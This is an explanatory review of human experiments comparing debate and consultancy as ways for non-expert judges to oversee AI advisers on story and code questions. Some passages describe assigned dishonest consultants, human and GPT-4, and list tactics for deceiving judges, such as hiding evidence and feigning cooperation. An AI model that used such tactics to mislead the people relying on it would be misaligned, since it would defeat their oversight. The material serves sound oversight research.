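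The remaining explanation, access to the story, has the most support. A judge who can't see the text learns about it only from the advisers, so even a one-sided argument with a genuine quotation gives the judge new information. The freelancers already had the story, and in the comparison condition they also had the best passages from both sides. An argument could help them only by explaining what those passages meant.

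The freelancers could read more of the story than readers might assume. At 250 words a minute, a judge in the two-turn study could read about 1,250 words in the five minutes allowed, a quarter of a typical story. Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates between people saw 3.5% on average, all of it chosen by the debaters. Carro and colleagues describe the 2022 experiments as short debates "without full information access". This can only refer to the judges, because the writers had read everything. Judges in the later, more successful experiments had even less access.

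Debate can still help judges who see the material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helped some AI judges with coding and logic problems that the judges could see in full, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. But that critic was free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer, so its choice of side was itself a clue. Parrish and colleagues assigned the sides, so only the content of an argument, not its existence, could help the judge decide whether an answer was right.

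The questions may also have been part of the problem. Parrish and colleagues reviewed a sample of the two-turn material and found that some questions had one true answer and one false one, while others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to an interpretive question could be defensible, with one merely better or more complete. Barnes had met a related difficulty in her own experiments. When a question depended on implied meaning, debaters often couldn't say what in the text had convinced them, so they had no evidence to show a judge. Barnes doubted that this was the main problem in the single-turn study, but no judge can make up for it when the honest side can't explain its answer.

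No experiment described here changed only the judge's access to the story. Khan and colleagues, for instance, also used AI debaters, longer exchanges and different judges. Access is the best-supported explanation of the 2022 results, but we don't know how much of the effect it explains.

### The missing consultancy condition

Neither study included consultancy, so the gap between debate and consultancy is unknown for both groups of freelancers. It could have been large even though the arguments didn't help. Suppose single-turn judges who saw only one side's argument and quotations had been right 62% of the time (an invented figure), because the misleading arguments drew them away from what they would have found for themselves. Debate, at about 71%, would then have beaten consultancy by 9 points but still fallen short of the 73% that judges reached with quotations alone. If consultancy had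 scored 75% instead, debate would have done worse than both consultancy and quotations alone.

Parrish and colleagues published the 2,944 arguments from the single-turn study, half of them for correct answers. A researcher could therefore still run the missing condition by showing each new judge one argument per question.

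## Debate-team judges at New York University and how much they differed

For their 2023 experiment, the New York University researchers replaced the freelancers with a group of mostly experienced debaters, who both argued and judged. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues also estimated how much the judges differed, and their estimates suggest that debate was the better protocol for most judges, though probably not all.

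### Judges who also argued

The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six researchers and one master's student. All the undergraduates and three of the researchers had at least a year of competitive debating experience. The master's student had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research, Michael (2024) recalled hiring half of the debate team.

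The same people served as both advisers and judges, so someone judging a consultancy might have spent the previous week defending a wrong answer about another story, an experience the freelance judges of 2022 did not have.

Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their results. To motivate them, the researchers kept separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, and asked everyone to maximise their average score.

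The judges' logarithmic scoring rule, with its deduction of 0.05 for each extra round, rewards them for reporting what they really believe. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. Reporting 70% gives an expected score, before any deduction for length, of

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ −0.88

Reporting 95% instead gives about −1.35. Exaggerating raises the score a little if the judge is right but lowers it a great deal if the judge is wrong. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" when honest reporting is always the best policy, and Michael and colleagues proved that theirs is.

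The researchers set the deduction for each round low enough that judges would keep going until they were very sure or had stopped learning anything. A judge who is 90% sure expects to score −0.47, and one who is 92% sure expects −0.40. The difference is larger than the 0.05 deduction, so another round is worthwhile even if it makes the judge only two percentage points surer. Many judges still stopped too soon. The researchers suspected that the effort of judging another round, which they had not allowed for, also discouraged judges from continuing.

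After each session, judges immediately learned the correct answer, and all participants filled in a survey about why the session had gone as it did. The group also met regularly to review sessions that had ended badly. In consultancies, judges were advised to request passages by line number, including from parts of the story the consultant had skipped, and to confront the consultant with a version of events that supported the other answer. Suggested tactics for dishonest consultants included denying that the story contained any evidence for the other answer and putting a suspicious judge at ease by seeming cooperative.

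Michael and colleagues coached people this heavily because they wanted to know how debate works once participants have adapted to each other's tactics, and they could collect only a limited number of sessions. Their judges were therefore more like a team in training than typical raters. It isn't obvious which protocol the training favoured. Competitive debating gives judges practice in weighing two sides, which should help them in debates. But participants already had plenty of experience with debates between people when the regular meetings began, so the meetings dealt mostly with consultancy and with GPT-4.

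### Results with human advisers and with GPT-4

| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The sample sizes imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 21 points, so there is reasonable evidence that debate did better, but the size of its advantage is poorly estimated.

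With GPT-4, the gap was −2 points, with an interval from roughly −15 to +10. The two gaps differ by about 12 points, but the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 29, so chance alone could have produced it. The results therefore don't establish that debate's advantage disappears when the advisers are weak. The evidence that the advisers changed the outcome comes more from what GPT-4 did in the sessions than from these four accuracies.

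A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped at once would score −1, and only the judges of human debates beat that on average. In the other conditions, judges were right at least 74% of the time but still scored worse than −1, because they lost points for extra rounds and made some very confident mistakes. A judge who puts 95% on the wrong answer loses 4.3 points before any deduction for rounds. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they went above 90%, and months of feedback did not correct this.

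Timing also complicates the comparison. The researchers collected debates between people from February to August 2023, but they introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 only in July. Participants joined and left at different times, and some worked much faster than others. The consultancies therefore had a somewhat different mix of judges from the debates, and those judges probably had more practice.

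### One story with two verdicts

Michael and colleagues published the transcripts for one question under all four conditions. They chose it because debate between people led to the right answer and consultancy did not, so the example illustrates that difference but doesn't show how common it was. The question is about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants them as scapegoats for a plan of his own, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

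The judge of the human debate at first gave the wrong answer a 70% chance and complained that the honest debater had not mentioned the arms. The debater replied, with some irritation, that the first quotation was about a cache of small arms. The judge apologised, moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

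Nobody judged the same story twice, so the consultancy had a different judge, and its consultant was defending the wrong answer. This judge worked harder, at one point asking what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer and later demanding the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant admitted that the police had arrested the Cubans, called the scapegoat theory a "tough sell", and never mentioned the invoice in the stolen car. After 11 speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and said the consultant could be hiding evidence.

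The less attentive judge got the right answer because an opponent objected, while the more persistent judge did not get it. When GPT-4 debated the same question, both sides relied on the same line, in which Pashkov favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The debater defending the wrong answer even quoted the discovery of the invoice, which was the other side's best evidence.

### Careless judges and hidden evidence

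Michael and colleagues went through every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several. The percentages they report correspond to 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies. The most common causes were these:

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest adviser used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% |
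| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

Judges missed a clear argument about equally often in both protocols, in 9 of 154 debates (6%) and 5 of 96 consultancies (5%). These errors make up a larger share of the mistakes in debate because debates had fewer mistakes overall. Consultancy differed because of hidden evidence, which contributed to wrong verdicts in 13 consultancies, or 14% of the total. That is more than the whole gap in error rates between the two protocols. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

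These counts give a rough estimate of how better judges would have changed the results. Suppose more attentive and patient judges had reached the right verdict in every session where the judge missed a clear argument or stopped after one round. Because the labels can overlap, that would have corrected 9 to 15 debates and 5 to 7 consultancies. Accuracy would have risen to 90–94% in debate and 79–81% in consultancy. The gap would have been 9 to 15 points, so it would probably have stayed about the same or grown.

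The estimate is generous to the judges, since some of those sessions had other problems too. The questions also limit how high it could be. Debaters who had read the stories thought that about 10% of the official answers were arguable and another 3% were probably or plainly wrong. From this, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time.

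The study's researchers disagreed about how much room for improvement remained. One expected careful judges to reach at least 90%. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, pointed out that the result had already taken many months of intensive work and suspected that few easy gains were left on *QuALITY*. Both could be right, since the result was only about eight points below the estimated ceiling.

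### The two judges who were never wrong

The two judges with perfect records in their 36 human debates were Julian Michael and David Rein, both authors of the paper. The paper does not name them, but Rein does in *All of David Rein's Comments + Replies*, and the paper's list of contributions confirms that both judged. Both also helped design the experiment. Michael led work on the software participants used, and Rein led work on the AI debaters.

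Rein put their share at about 20% of correct verdicts in human debates. The paper's figures imply 130 correct verdicts, so their 36 would be closer to 28%. Either way, two people with inside knowledge of the experiment noticeably affected the result. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%.

The 84% for debate partly reflects how many debates Michael and Rein happened to judge, since it falls to 80% without them. The six-point difference between that 80% and the 74% for consultancy is not a reliable measure of the true gap, because the consultancy figure may include sessions that the two judged, and a fair comparison would remove them from both sides. Dropping the best performers after seeing the results also makes debate look worse than it was.

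Half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged, but luck could explain some of these high scores. If the 19 participants had shared the 154 debates equally, each would have judged about eight and needed a perfect record to reach 90%. Even if all of them had a true accuracy of 84%, about a quarter would have managed this by luck. The actual share was half, which suggests that the judges differed in skill, but not enormously.

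### Separating the judges from the protocol

Because the mix of judges changed during the study, Michael and colleagues checked their main result with a mixed-effects model. This is a statistical model that estimates the average effect of each condition while allowing individual judges to be better or worse than average, both in general and in particular conditions. In words, the model is:

log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + effect of the condition + judge's general skill + judge's extra skill in that condition

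The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A value of 0 means 50%, and higher values mean a better chance of a correct verdict. The baseline, which describes an average judge in a human debate, was 1.8. That converts to

1 / (1 + e^−1.8) ≈ 86%

The estimated effect of switching to consultancy with people was −0.7, which lowers the same judge to 1.1, or 75%. After adjusting for who was judging, debate's lead is still statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

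The model also estimates how widely judges were spread around these averages. The variance of general skill was 0.2, so its standard deviation was √0.2, or about 0.45. About two-thirds of judges should lie within one standard deviation of the average. For human debate this means log-odds between 1.35 and 2.25, or accuracies between 79% and 90%. The other conditions each have an extra variance of their own. If a judge's extra skill in a condition is independent of the judge's general skill, the two variances add up, with these results:

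| Who argued | Protocol | Effect | Extra variance | Average judge | Range for about two-thirds of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 0 | 0 | 86% | 79% to 90% |
| People | Consultancy | −0.7 | 0.3 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | −0.5 | 0.6 | 79% | 60% to 90% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 0.0 | 2.8 | 86% | 52% to 97% |

The 86% for GPT-4 consultancy describes a judge in the middle of the group. The judges' average was lower, at 80%, because their accuracy varied widely and could fall much further below 86% than it could rise above it.

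The model was bound to give human debate something like the narrowest range, because Michael and colleagues used it as the reference condition, which fixes its extra variance at zero. If the effects are independent, no other condition can show a smaller spread. The narrow range fits the idea that an opponent makes up for a judge's weaknesses, but human debate's rank as the narrowest is not evidence for it. The size of the differences between conditions is still informative.

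### Which judges would do better with a consultant

Some judges may do better with a consultant even though debate leads on average. Michael and colleagues did not calculate how many, but their estimates allow a rough answer.

A judge's general skill counts equally under both protocols, so the comparison depends only on the judge's own consultancy effect. This effect averages −0.7 across judges, with a variance of 0.3, or a standard deviation of about 0.55. Consultancy is the better protocol for a judge whose effect is above zero, which is about 1.28 standard deviations (0.7 / 0.55) above the average. In a normal distribution, about 10% of cases lie beyond that point, which would be about two judges in a group of 19.

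With GPT-4, judges do better with consultancy by 0.5 on average, but about 39% of judges would do better with debate if a judge's extra skills in the two conditions are independent. The variance of the difference is then 0.6 + 2.8 = 3.4, and the standard deviation is about 1.84. Debate comes out ahead for judges who are more than 0.5 / 1.84, or 0.27, standard deviations from the average in debate's direction.

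Neither percentage is precise. With a p-value of 0.0487, the average effect of human consultancy could be anywhere from about −1.4 to just below zero. Assuming the same variance, about 36% of judges would do better with a consultant if the average effect were −0.2, but only about 1% would if it were −1.2. The variances are also uncertain because they come from 19 people, with only a handful of sessions each in some conditions.

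Among judges with similar training who followed the same rules, the choice of judge seems to have mattered moderately when people argued and a great deal when GPT-4 did. If that is right, how much the judge matters depends partly on the advisers, and the conclusions of a study with weak advisers are more likely to depend on who judged.

### Catching GPT-4 in a lie

GPT-4 had weaknesses as a consultant that some judges learned to exploit. In the feedback meetings, participants recommended asking it to summarise the whole story or discuss the other answer, because its replies often revealed when it was defending the wrong answer. They also suggested threatening to vote against it unless it replied only with quotations. Judges who knew these tricks had a big advantage over those who did not, which may be why judges differed so much in GPT-4's consultancies. Michael and colleagues did not test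 whether the tricks explain the differences, but some of them would have been little use against a debate-team undergraduate.

Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. The pattern was reversed with human consultants, where judges were right in 60% of the dishonest sessions. Their overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, which implies about 88% in the honest sessions if the two kinds were about equally common. To explain the GPT-4 results, Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can detect a dishonest consultant who lies clumsily, but still have some doubts about an honest one who argues clumsily. They add that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar, and that more work on its instructions might have made it a better one.

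Judges believed human consultants about 64% of the time and GPT-4 about 44% of the time. An even split between honest and dishonest consultants would justify 50%, so judges trusted the humans a little too much and GPT-4 slightly too little. An AI judge in a later experiment was easier to win over. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before it was trained as a judge and before the consultant was trained to persuade.

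The researchers on that project, who included Michael and Rein, wanted a judge that was harder to exploit. They trained GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts from the 19 New York University judges and from the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. This made it more accurate in both debate and consultancy, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The trained model then supplied the rewards for training new debaters and consultants.

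## Screened annotators judging debates between language models

In Khan and colleagues' human experiments, paid annotators judged arguments written by language models. They chose the correct answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. This 10-point gap matches the one found at New York University when people argued. Annotators also differed less in accuracy in debates than in consultancies. This supports the idea that debate depends less on who is judging, but chance would produce part of the pattern, and the researchers had already removed nearly a third of the annotators.

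### How 30 annotators became 21

Khan and colleagues recruited the annotators through Pareto, relying on the platform's referrals and vetting to find fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning skills. They did not ask for debating experience or any professional background.

In the first week, each of the 30 recruits judged 24 easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*, split equally between static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. They saw the correct answer after each question. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and saw no answers. The researchers withheld these answers to mimic real use, in which people could train on easy questions with known answers but would then have to supervise hard ones whose answers nobody has.

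The researchers applied the same reasoning to screening. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality, rather than ranking recruits by accuracy on the hard questions. Nine of the 30 recruits left. The bottom quarter accounts for seven or eight of them, so poor explanations alone can have ruled out only one or two.

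Agreement worked as a substitute for accuracy. When the researchers checked afterwards, the two measures put the annotators in very similar orders, as one would expect if the consensus is usually right. Suppose a judge is right with probability *a*, the consensus is right with probability *c*, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

If the consensus is right 95% of the time, a judge who is 90% accurate agrees with it 86% of the time, and a judge who is 70% accurate agrees 68% of the time. Khan and colleagues therefore removed mostly the less accurate judges, without using the correct answers to choose them. The method would fail when most judges make the same mistake, because a judge who avoided it would look inaccurate.

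The 21 annotators who stayed were very experienced at judging transcripts by the time of the main test. They had made 2,362 judgements in seven pilot experiments, or about 112 each, on top of the 48 from training and screening. The New York University participants judged about 22 sessions each on average. However, the annotators got no feedback after the first week, and their practice was weighted slightly towards debate because one pilot gave every judge 16 debates and no consultancies. They also weren't recruited for experience in reading comprehension and never read the stories, so it would be misleading to call them "experienced reading-comprehension judges".

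The researchers also had to teach the judges how to express confidence. At first they displayed a score based on a proper scoring rule, but many judges found it confusing and decided to claim maximum confidence every time. The researchers removed the score, asked the judges to report confidence that matched their accuracy, and had them all complete a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus, which took an hour or two.

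### Giving every judge every protocol

The main test used 47 questions, each about a different story. Khan and colleagues assigned protocols to questions with a Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. With four judges and four questions, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Static debate | Interactive debate | Static consultancy | Interactive consultancy |
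| Judge B | Interactive debate | Static consultancy | Interactive consultancy | Static debate |
| Judge C | Static consultancy | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Interactive debate |
| Judge D | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Interactive debate | Static consultancy |

Every judge uses all four protocols, and every question appears under all four, but no judge sees the same question twice. A careless judge or a hard question therefore lowers the accuracy of all four protocols about equally. In the New York University study, the mix of judges differed between conditions, and the researchers needed a statistical model to correct for it.

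In the interactive versions, judges could comment once after each of the first two rounds, and then waited 30 to 60 seconds for the models to reply. Judges gave their confidence in steps of five percentage points, from 5% to 95%, but could not choose 50%. They also had to explain each decision in writing.

The models produced a new transcript for every judgement, so two judges with the same question and protocol read different arguments. A difference between their verdicts could therefore come from the judges or the transcripts.

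### Accuracy and mistakes

The 21 judges made 953 judgements in the main test. Debate beat consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. With about 238 judgements per protocol, these p-values correspond to gaps of very roughly 11 points in the static version and 6 or 7 in the interactive one. The smaller interactive gap may mean that judges did slightly better with a lone consultant when they could ask the questions themselves, although the researchers found no significant differences between static and interactive sessions.

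For the two versions combined, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 5 to 15 points, narrower than the 0 to 21 points for human advisers at New York University. The first interval treats the judgements as independent, but repeated judgements of the same 47 questions are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

The unaided baseline of 60% came from a later experiment with 24 different questions, so the 28-point difference between unaided judges and judges of debates is approximate.

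In debates, the annotators' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their static debate judgements, and 94% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the remaining judgements must have been about 77% correct, even though the annotators had given them confidences of only 55% to 70%. The New York University judges, who learned the answer after every session, were overconfident when they reported very high confidence. The annotators could not report confidence above 95%, which prevented the most extreme errors of that kind.

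Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, much as Michael and colleagues had done. Multiplying the share of mistakes with each cause by the overall error rate gives the percentage of all sessions in which that cause contributed to a wrong verdict. The New York University columns cover sessions between people.

| Contributing cause | Debates, annotators | Debates, New York University | Consultancies, annotators | Consultancies, New York University |
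|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 1% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Honest adviser used the evidence poorly | 8% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | Not applicable | 16% | 14% |

The two teams may have applied their labels differently, so small differences mean little. Still, the annotators seem to have made fewer mistakes of their own than the mostly experienced debaters, perhaps because the annotators could not stop after one round. They did no better with hidden evidence. That problem affected a share of sessions larger than the gap between debate and consultancy, as it had at New York University, so it persisted even though the judges and advisers were all different.

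Better judges would probably still have been more accurate in debate than in consultancy. If the annotators had never been inattentive, illogical, too trusting or misled by intuition, and had never clicked the wrong answer by accident, they would have avoided 25–36% of their errors in debate and 14–35% in consultancy. These figures are ranges because one session can have several error labels. Accuracy would have risen to 91–92% in debate and 81–86% in consultancy, a gap of 5 to 11 points. The estimate assumes that judges get no better at extracting hidden evidence. If they did, consultancy would gain more.

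Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often by repeating old ones or overlooking a line that would have settled the question.

### Why the judges differed less in debates

In Khan and colleagues' plots, accuracy varied more from judge to judge in consultancy than in debate, mostly because of the sessions with dishonest consultants. With honest consultants, it varied about as much as in debate.

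Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilots, 12 found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. These answers fit the idea that an opponent supplies evidence the judge would otherwise have to draw out. Weighing two sets of verified quotations probably takes less skill than working out what a single consultant has omitted.

However, judges' consultancy scores would have varied more than their debate scores even if all 21 judges had been equally good. Each judged about 23 debates and 23 consultancies, and only about 11 of the consultancies had a dishonest consultant. If accuracy was about 88% with honest consultants, as in debates, it must have been about 68% with dishonest ones to average 78%. A score from 11 sessions at 68% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points from chance alone. The standard deviation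 is about 7 points for a judge's debate score and 8 for a judge's score across all consultancies.

Some of the extra variation with dishonest consultants is therefore noise from small samples. Khan and colleagues don't separate this noise from real differences in skill, so their comparison can't show how much more the judges' skill mattered in consultancy.

Skill at questioning can't be the whole explanation either, because the comparison combines static and interactive sessions, and in the static consultancies a language model had already asked the questions. Any real differences between judges there came from how they read the transcript, such as how readily they suspected an omission.

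### What the nine missing annotators could have changed

The screening selected the 21 judges who had agreed most with one another and explained themselves best. Debate worked about equally well for all of them, but it might not for less careful people.

Invented figures can illustrate how keeping the other nine annotators could have changed the result. If they had scored 65% in both debates and consultancies, overall accuracy would have been 81% in debate and 74% in consultancy, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 7. If they had scored 85% in debates but only 50% in consultancies, the gap would have grown to about 17 points.

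The screening method gives some reason to expect a larger gap. Two recruits with the same question could face consultants defending opposite answers, so a recruit who believed every consultant would often have disagreed with the consensus. Screening would tend to remove such recruits, who do badly in consultancy but may do reasonably well in debate. It would also remove careless readers, who could do badly in both.

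The evidence needed to settle this should exist, because the nine judges had each judged 12 debates and 12 consultancies on hard questions before they left, which makes 108 of each. Khan and colleagues did not report how accurate these judges were under each protocol.

### Pooling several judges' verdicts

Each question had four to eight judgements under each protocol, so Khan and colleagues could test ways of combining them. The best methods gave confident judges more weight. For example, if two judges each give answer A a 60% chance and a third gives answer B a 95% chance, a simple majority picks A. Adding the probabilities gives 1.25 for A and 1.75 for B, so the weighted vote picks B.

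Weighted voting raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, or one or two wrong answers on 47 questions. If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent errors, a simple majority would be right about 99% of the time. The actual accuracy was close to that, so the judges mostly erred on different questions.

Pooling judges also helped in consultancy, but debate stayed ahead. No protocol gained more than about 10 points from pooling, so several judges of consultancies together did at best about as well as one judge of a debate.

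Pooling would make the choice of individual judges less important, since one person's mistake would rarely decide the result. But each pooled verdict came from a separate transcript, so the gain may come as much from using several debates as from using several judges. An honest debater that misses the decisive quotation in one debate may find it in another. Khan and colleagues left open which mattered more. Showing the same static transcript to several judges would separate the two effects.

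### GPT-4 as adviser in front of two groups of judges

At New York University, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued. Khan and colleagues' first pilot used the same version of the model, GPT-4-32k, but with their own annotators as judges. Among published experiments, this pilot comes closest to keeping the same AI advisers while changing the human judges.

In the pilot, debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy. Accuracy in static debates was between 86% and 92% in every experiment that Khan and colleagues ran with GPT-4 models, including the pilot. In the New York University experiment, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. The annotators may not be the reason for the difference in results, because much else changed too.

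| | New York University | First pilot with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Mostly experienced debaters, who also argued | Screened annotators, who only judged |
| Feedback | Correct answer after every session | None after the training week |
| Incentives | Leaderboard, with points lost for extra rounds | No score or leaderboard |
| Rounds | Until the judge stopped, about four on average | Three |
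| Length limits | 750 characters a turn for debaters, 1,500 for consultants | None enforced |
| Judge's part | Always wrote to the advisers | Wrote to them only in interactive sessions |
| Questions | Some with arguable answers | Stricter selection, with a check of each by hand |
| Instructions to GPT-4 | Perhaps not refined enough, according to Michael and colleagues | A different set |

The length limits could have directly affected the gap between debate and consultancy, because without them two debaters in the pilot could easily write more than one consultant could. Khan and colleagues later worried that debate was winning because its transcripts were longer, so in their sixth pilot they gave consultants twice the word limit. Debate still won, so length doesn't fully explain the gap, although by then the adviser was the newer GPT-4-Turbo.

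Clearer questions probably raised accuracy under both protocols. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had rated as answerable and unambiguous. Their pooled judges reached up to 98% accuracy, well above the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues had estimated a perfect judge would score on the questions in their own study.

What the judges had learned may partly explain the difference in results. The New York University judges had learned tricks for exposing GPT-4 as a dishonest consultant, which would have raised their accuracy in consultancy and narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy. The annotators had no feedback from which to learn such tricks. But the tricks can't explain why the New York University judges were also less accurate in debates.

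The two results may not conflict. The New York University estimate of the gap was so imprecise that debate could have been up to 10 points better, so a true advantage of five points, for example, would be consistent with both studies. The pilot therefore doesn't show that changing the judges changed the outcome.

Khan and colleagues' other pilots come closer to isolating the effect of the advisers, because the judges stayed the same. Debate accuracy remained between 86% and 92% while the researchers varied the GPT-4 model, the instructions and the length of the arguments, which ranged from about 80 to 350 words in one comparison. Accuracy fell below that range when they switched to the weaker advisers Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The questions differed each time, but the results suggest that the advisers' ability affected these judges' accuracy more than the details of the set-up did.

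In an online discussion of the paper, Dan Valentine, who ran the human experiments, described a more direct swap of judges, in which the team gave the New York University transcripts of human advisers to GPT-4 to judge. Debate again beat consultancy, and GPT-4 agreed with the human judges much more often in debates than in consultancies.

This fits the view that the judge matters less in debate, but some of the extra agreement follows from higher accuracy alone. Two judges with independent errors agree on 73% of questions if each is right 84% of the time, but on only 62% if each is right 74% of the time. The original transcripts also contained the human judges' comments, some of which showed how they were leaning. If the team left these in, GPT-4 could have picked up the human verdict from them. Valentine gave no figures. The check also replaced people with a language model, so it doesn't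 show how a different group of people would have judged the same transcripts.

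## Non-programmers judging code, and the evidence on specialist judges

In 2024, researchers at New York University gave arguments about computer code to five people who had judged arguments about stories for Khan and colleagues. None of them could program. They picked the right answer in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, a difference that chance could easily produce. The dishonest consultants were also so unconvincing that the result is weak evidence about either protocol.

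No published experiment seems to have compared debate with consultancy using specialist judges in any field, including programmers judging code. The closest evidence comes from programmers and doctors who checked a single AI's work, and they also accepted many wrong answers.

### Code the judges could see but not understand

A non-programmer can look at code and have no idea what it will do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a similar example to explain why people may struggle to supervise capable models.

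*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes pilots in which each question showed a function (a short piece of code), an input and two possible outputs. GPT-4 had invented the wrong output. In each pilot, all five judges answered the same four questions, each judging two as debates and two as consultancies, and they could search the web. The first pilot used HumanEval, a collection of fairly easy programming problems. When every consultancy ended in the right verdict, the researchers switched to harder problems from another collection, APPS, and also changed the adviser.

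| Pilot | Adviser | Protocol | Correct verdicts | Average confidence in the correct answer | Average turns | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4-Turbo | Debate | 8 of 10 | 75.5% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| First | GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy | 10 of 10 | 82% | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Second | Claude 3 Opus | Debate | 8 of 10 | 65.5% | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Second | Claude 3 Opus | Consultancy | 9 of 10 | 70% | 8.1 | 0.8 |

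Across the pilots, judges were correct 80% of the time with debate and 95% with consultancy. If the protocol made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.34 by Fisher's exact test. The 95% confidence interval for debate's accuracy minus consultancy's runs from roughly −37 to +7 points, which just excludes the 10-point lead that debate had on stories. But that calculation treats the 40 verdicts as independent, and they concerned only eight questions, so the true uncertainty is larger.

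Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot came from one question, which asked what a function outputs. The function starts with 8, writes down the remainder after dividing by 3, subtracts 3, and repeats until nothing is left. The remainders of 8, 5 and 2 are all 2, so the output is 222. The other option was 22, which is 8 written in base 3. The code looks almost exactly like the standard method for converting a number to another base, but it subtracts where the standard method divides. Someone who knew the standard method and skimmed that line could have argued for 22 in good faith.

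### How the judges caught the liars

Another function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". The input was "Hello world", so the correct answer was 0, but one consultant had to argue that it was 1. When the judge kept asking for a justification, the consultant said the function applied an "abstract evaluative condition" that the text met metaphorically. The judge cited this wording as evidence that the consultant had no solid justification.

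In a debate about counting palindromes, the debater with the wrong answer claimed that even numbers were more likely to be palindromes, retracted the claim a turn later, and then admitted that its answer was implausible. A programmer would not have needed the debate to rule out that answer, because the function returns its result in round brackets and the wrong option had square ones.

These judges were mostly detecting evasion and contradiction, which takes no knowledge of code. The same method could also lead them to trust an adviser for a poor reason, because one that lied consistently would seem just as trustworthy. In the second pilot, one judge believed a consultant because it gave the same list of four numbers however the judge phrased the question. One of the numbers was wrong, but the last, which was the output, happened to be right, so the judge still reached the correct answer.

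The average confidences in the two pilots imply that seven of the 20 consultants were dishonest, and the judges caught all seven. The only wrong verdict in consultancy came from doubting an honest consultant. In Khan and colleagues' story experiment, dishonest consultants fooled the judges about a third of the time. At that rate, seven dishonest consultants would all fail only about 6% of the time.

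The researchers had planned to use consultancy to check the experiment. Dishonest consultants should have won often if the models could exploit the judges' ignorance of code. They didn't, so the researchers concluded that the set-up was not a valid test and did not count the result against debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed vague even when told to discuss specific lines. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if its instructions hinted at deception, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest advisers also made more mistakes on them. Giving the dishonest models a doctored record of the code running had little effect.

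This explains the high accuracy in consultancy better than it explains the four wrong verdicts in debate, since a weak liar should lose debates too. The honest debaters' mistakes are a plausible cause of those verdicts, but four cases are too few to tell.

### Did experience of judging carry over?

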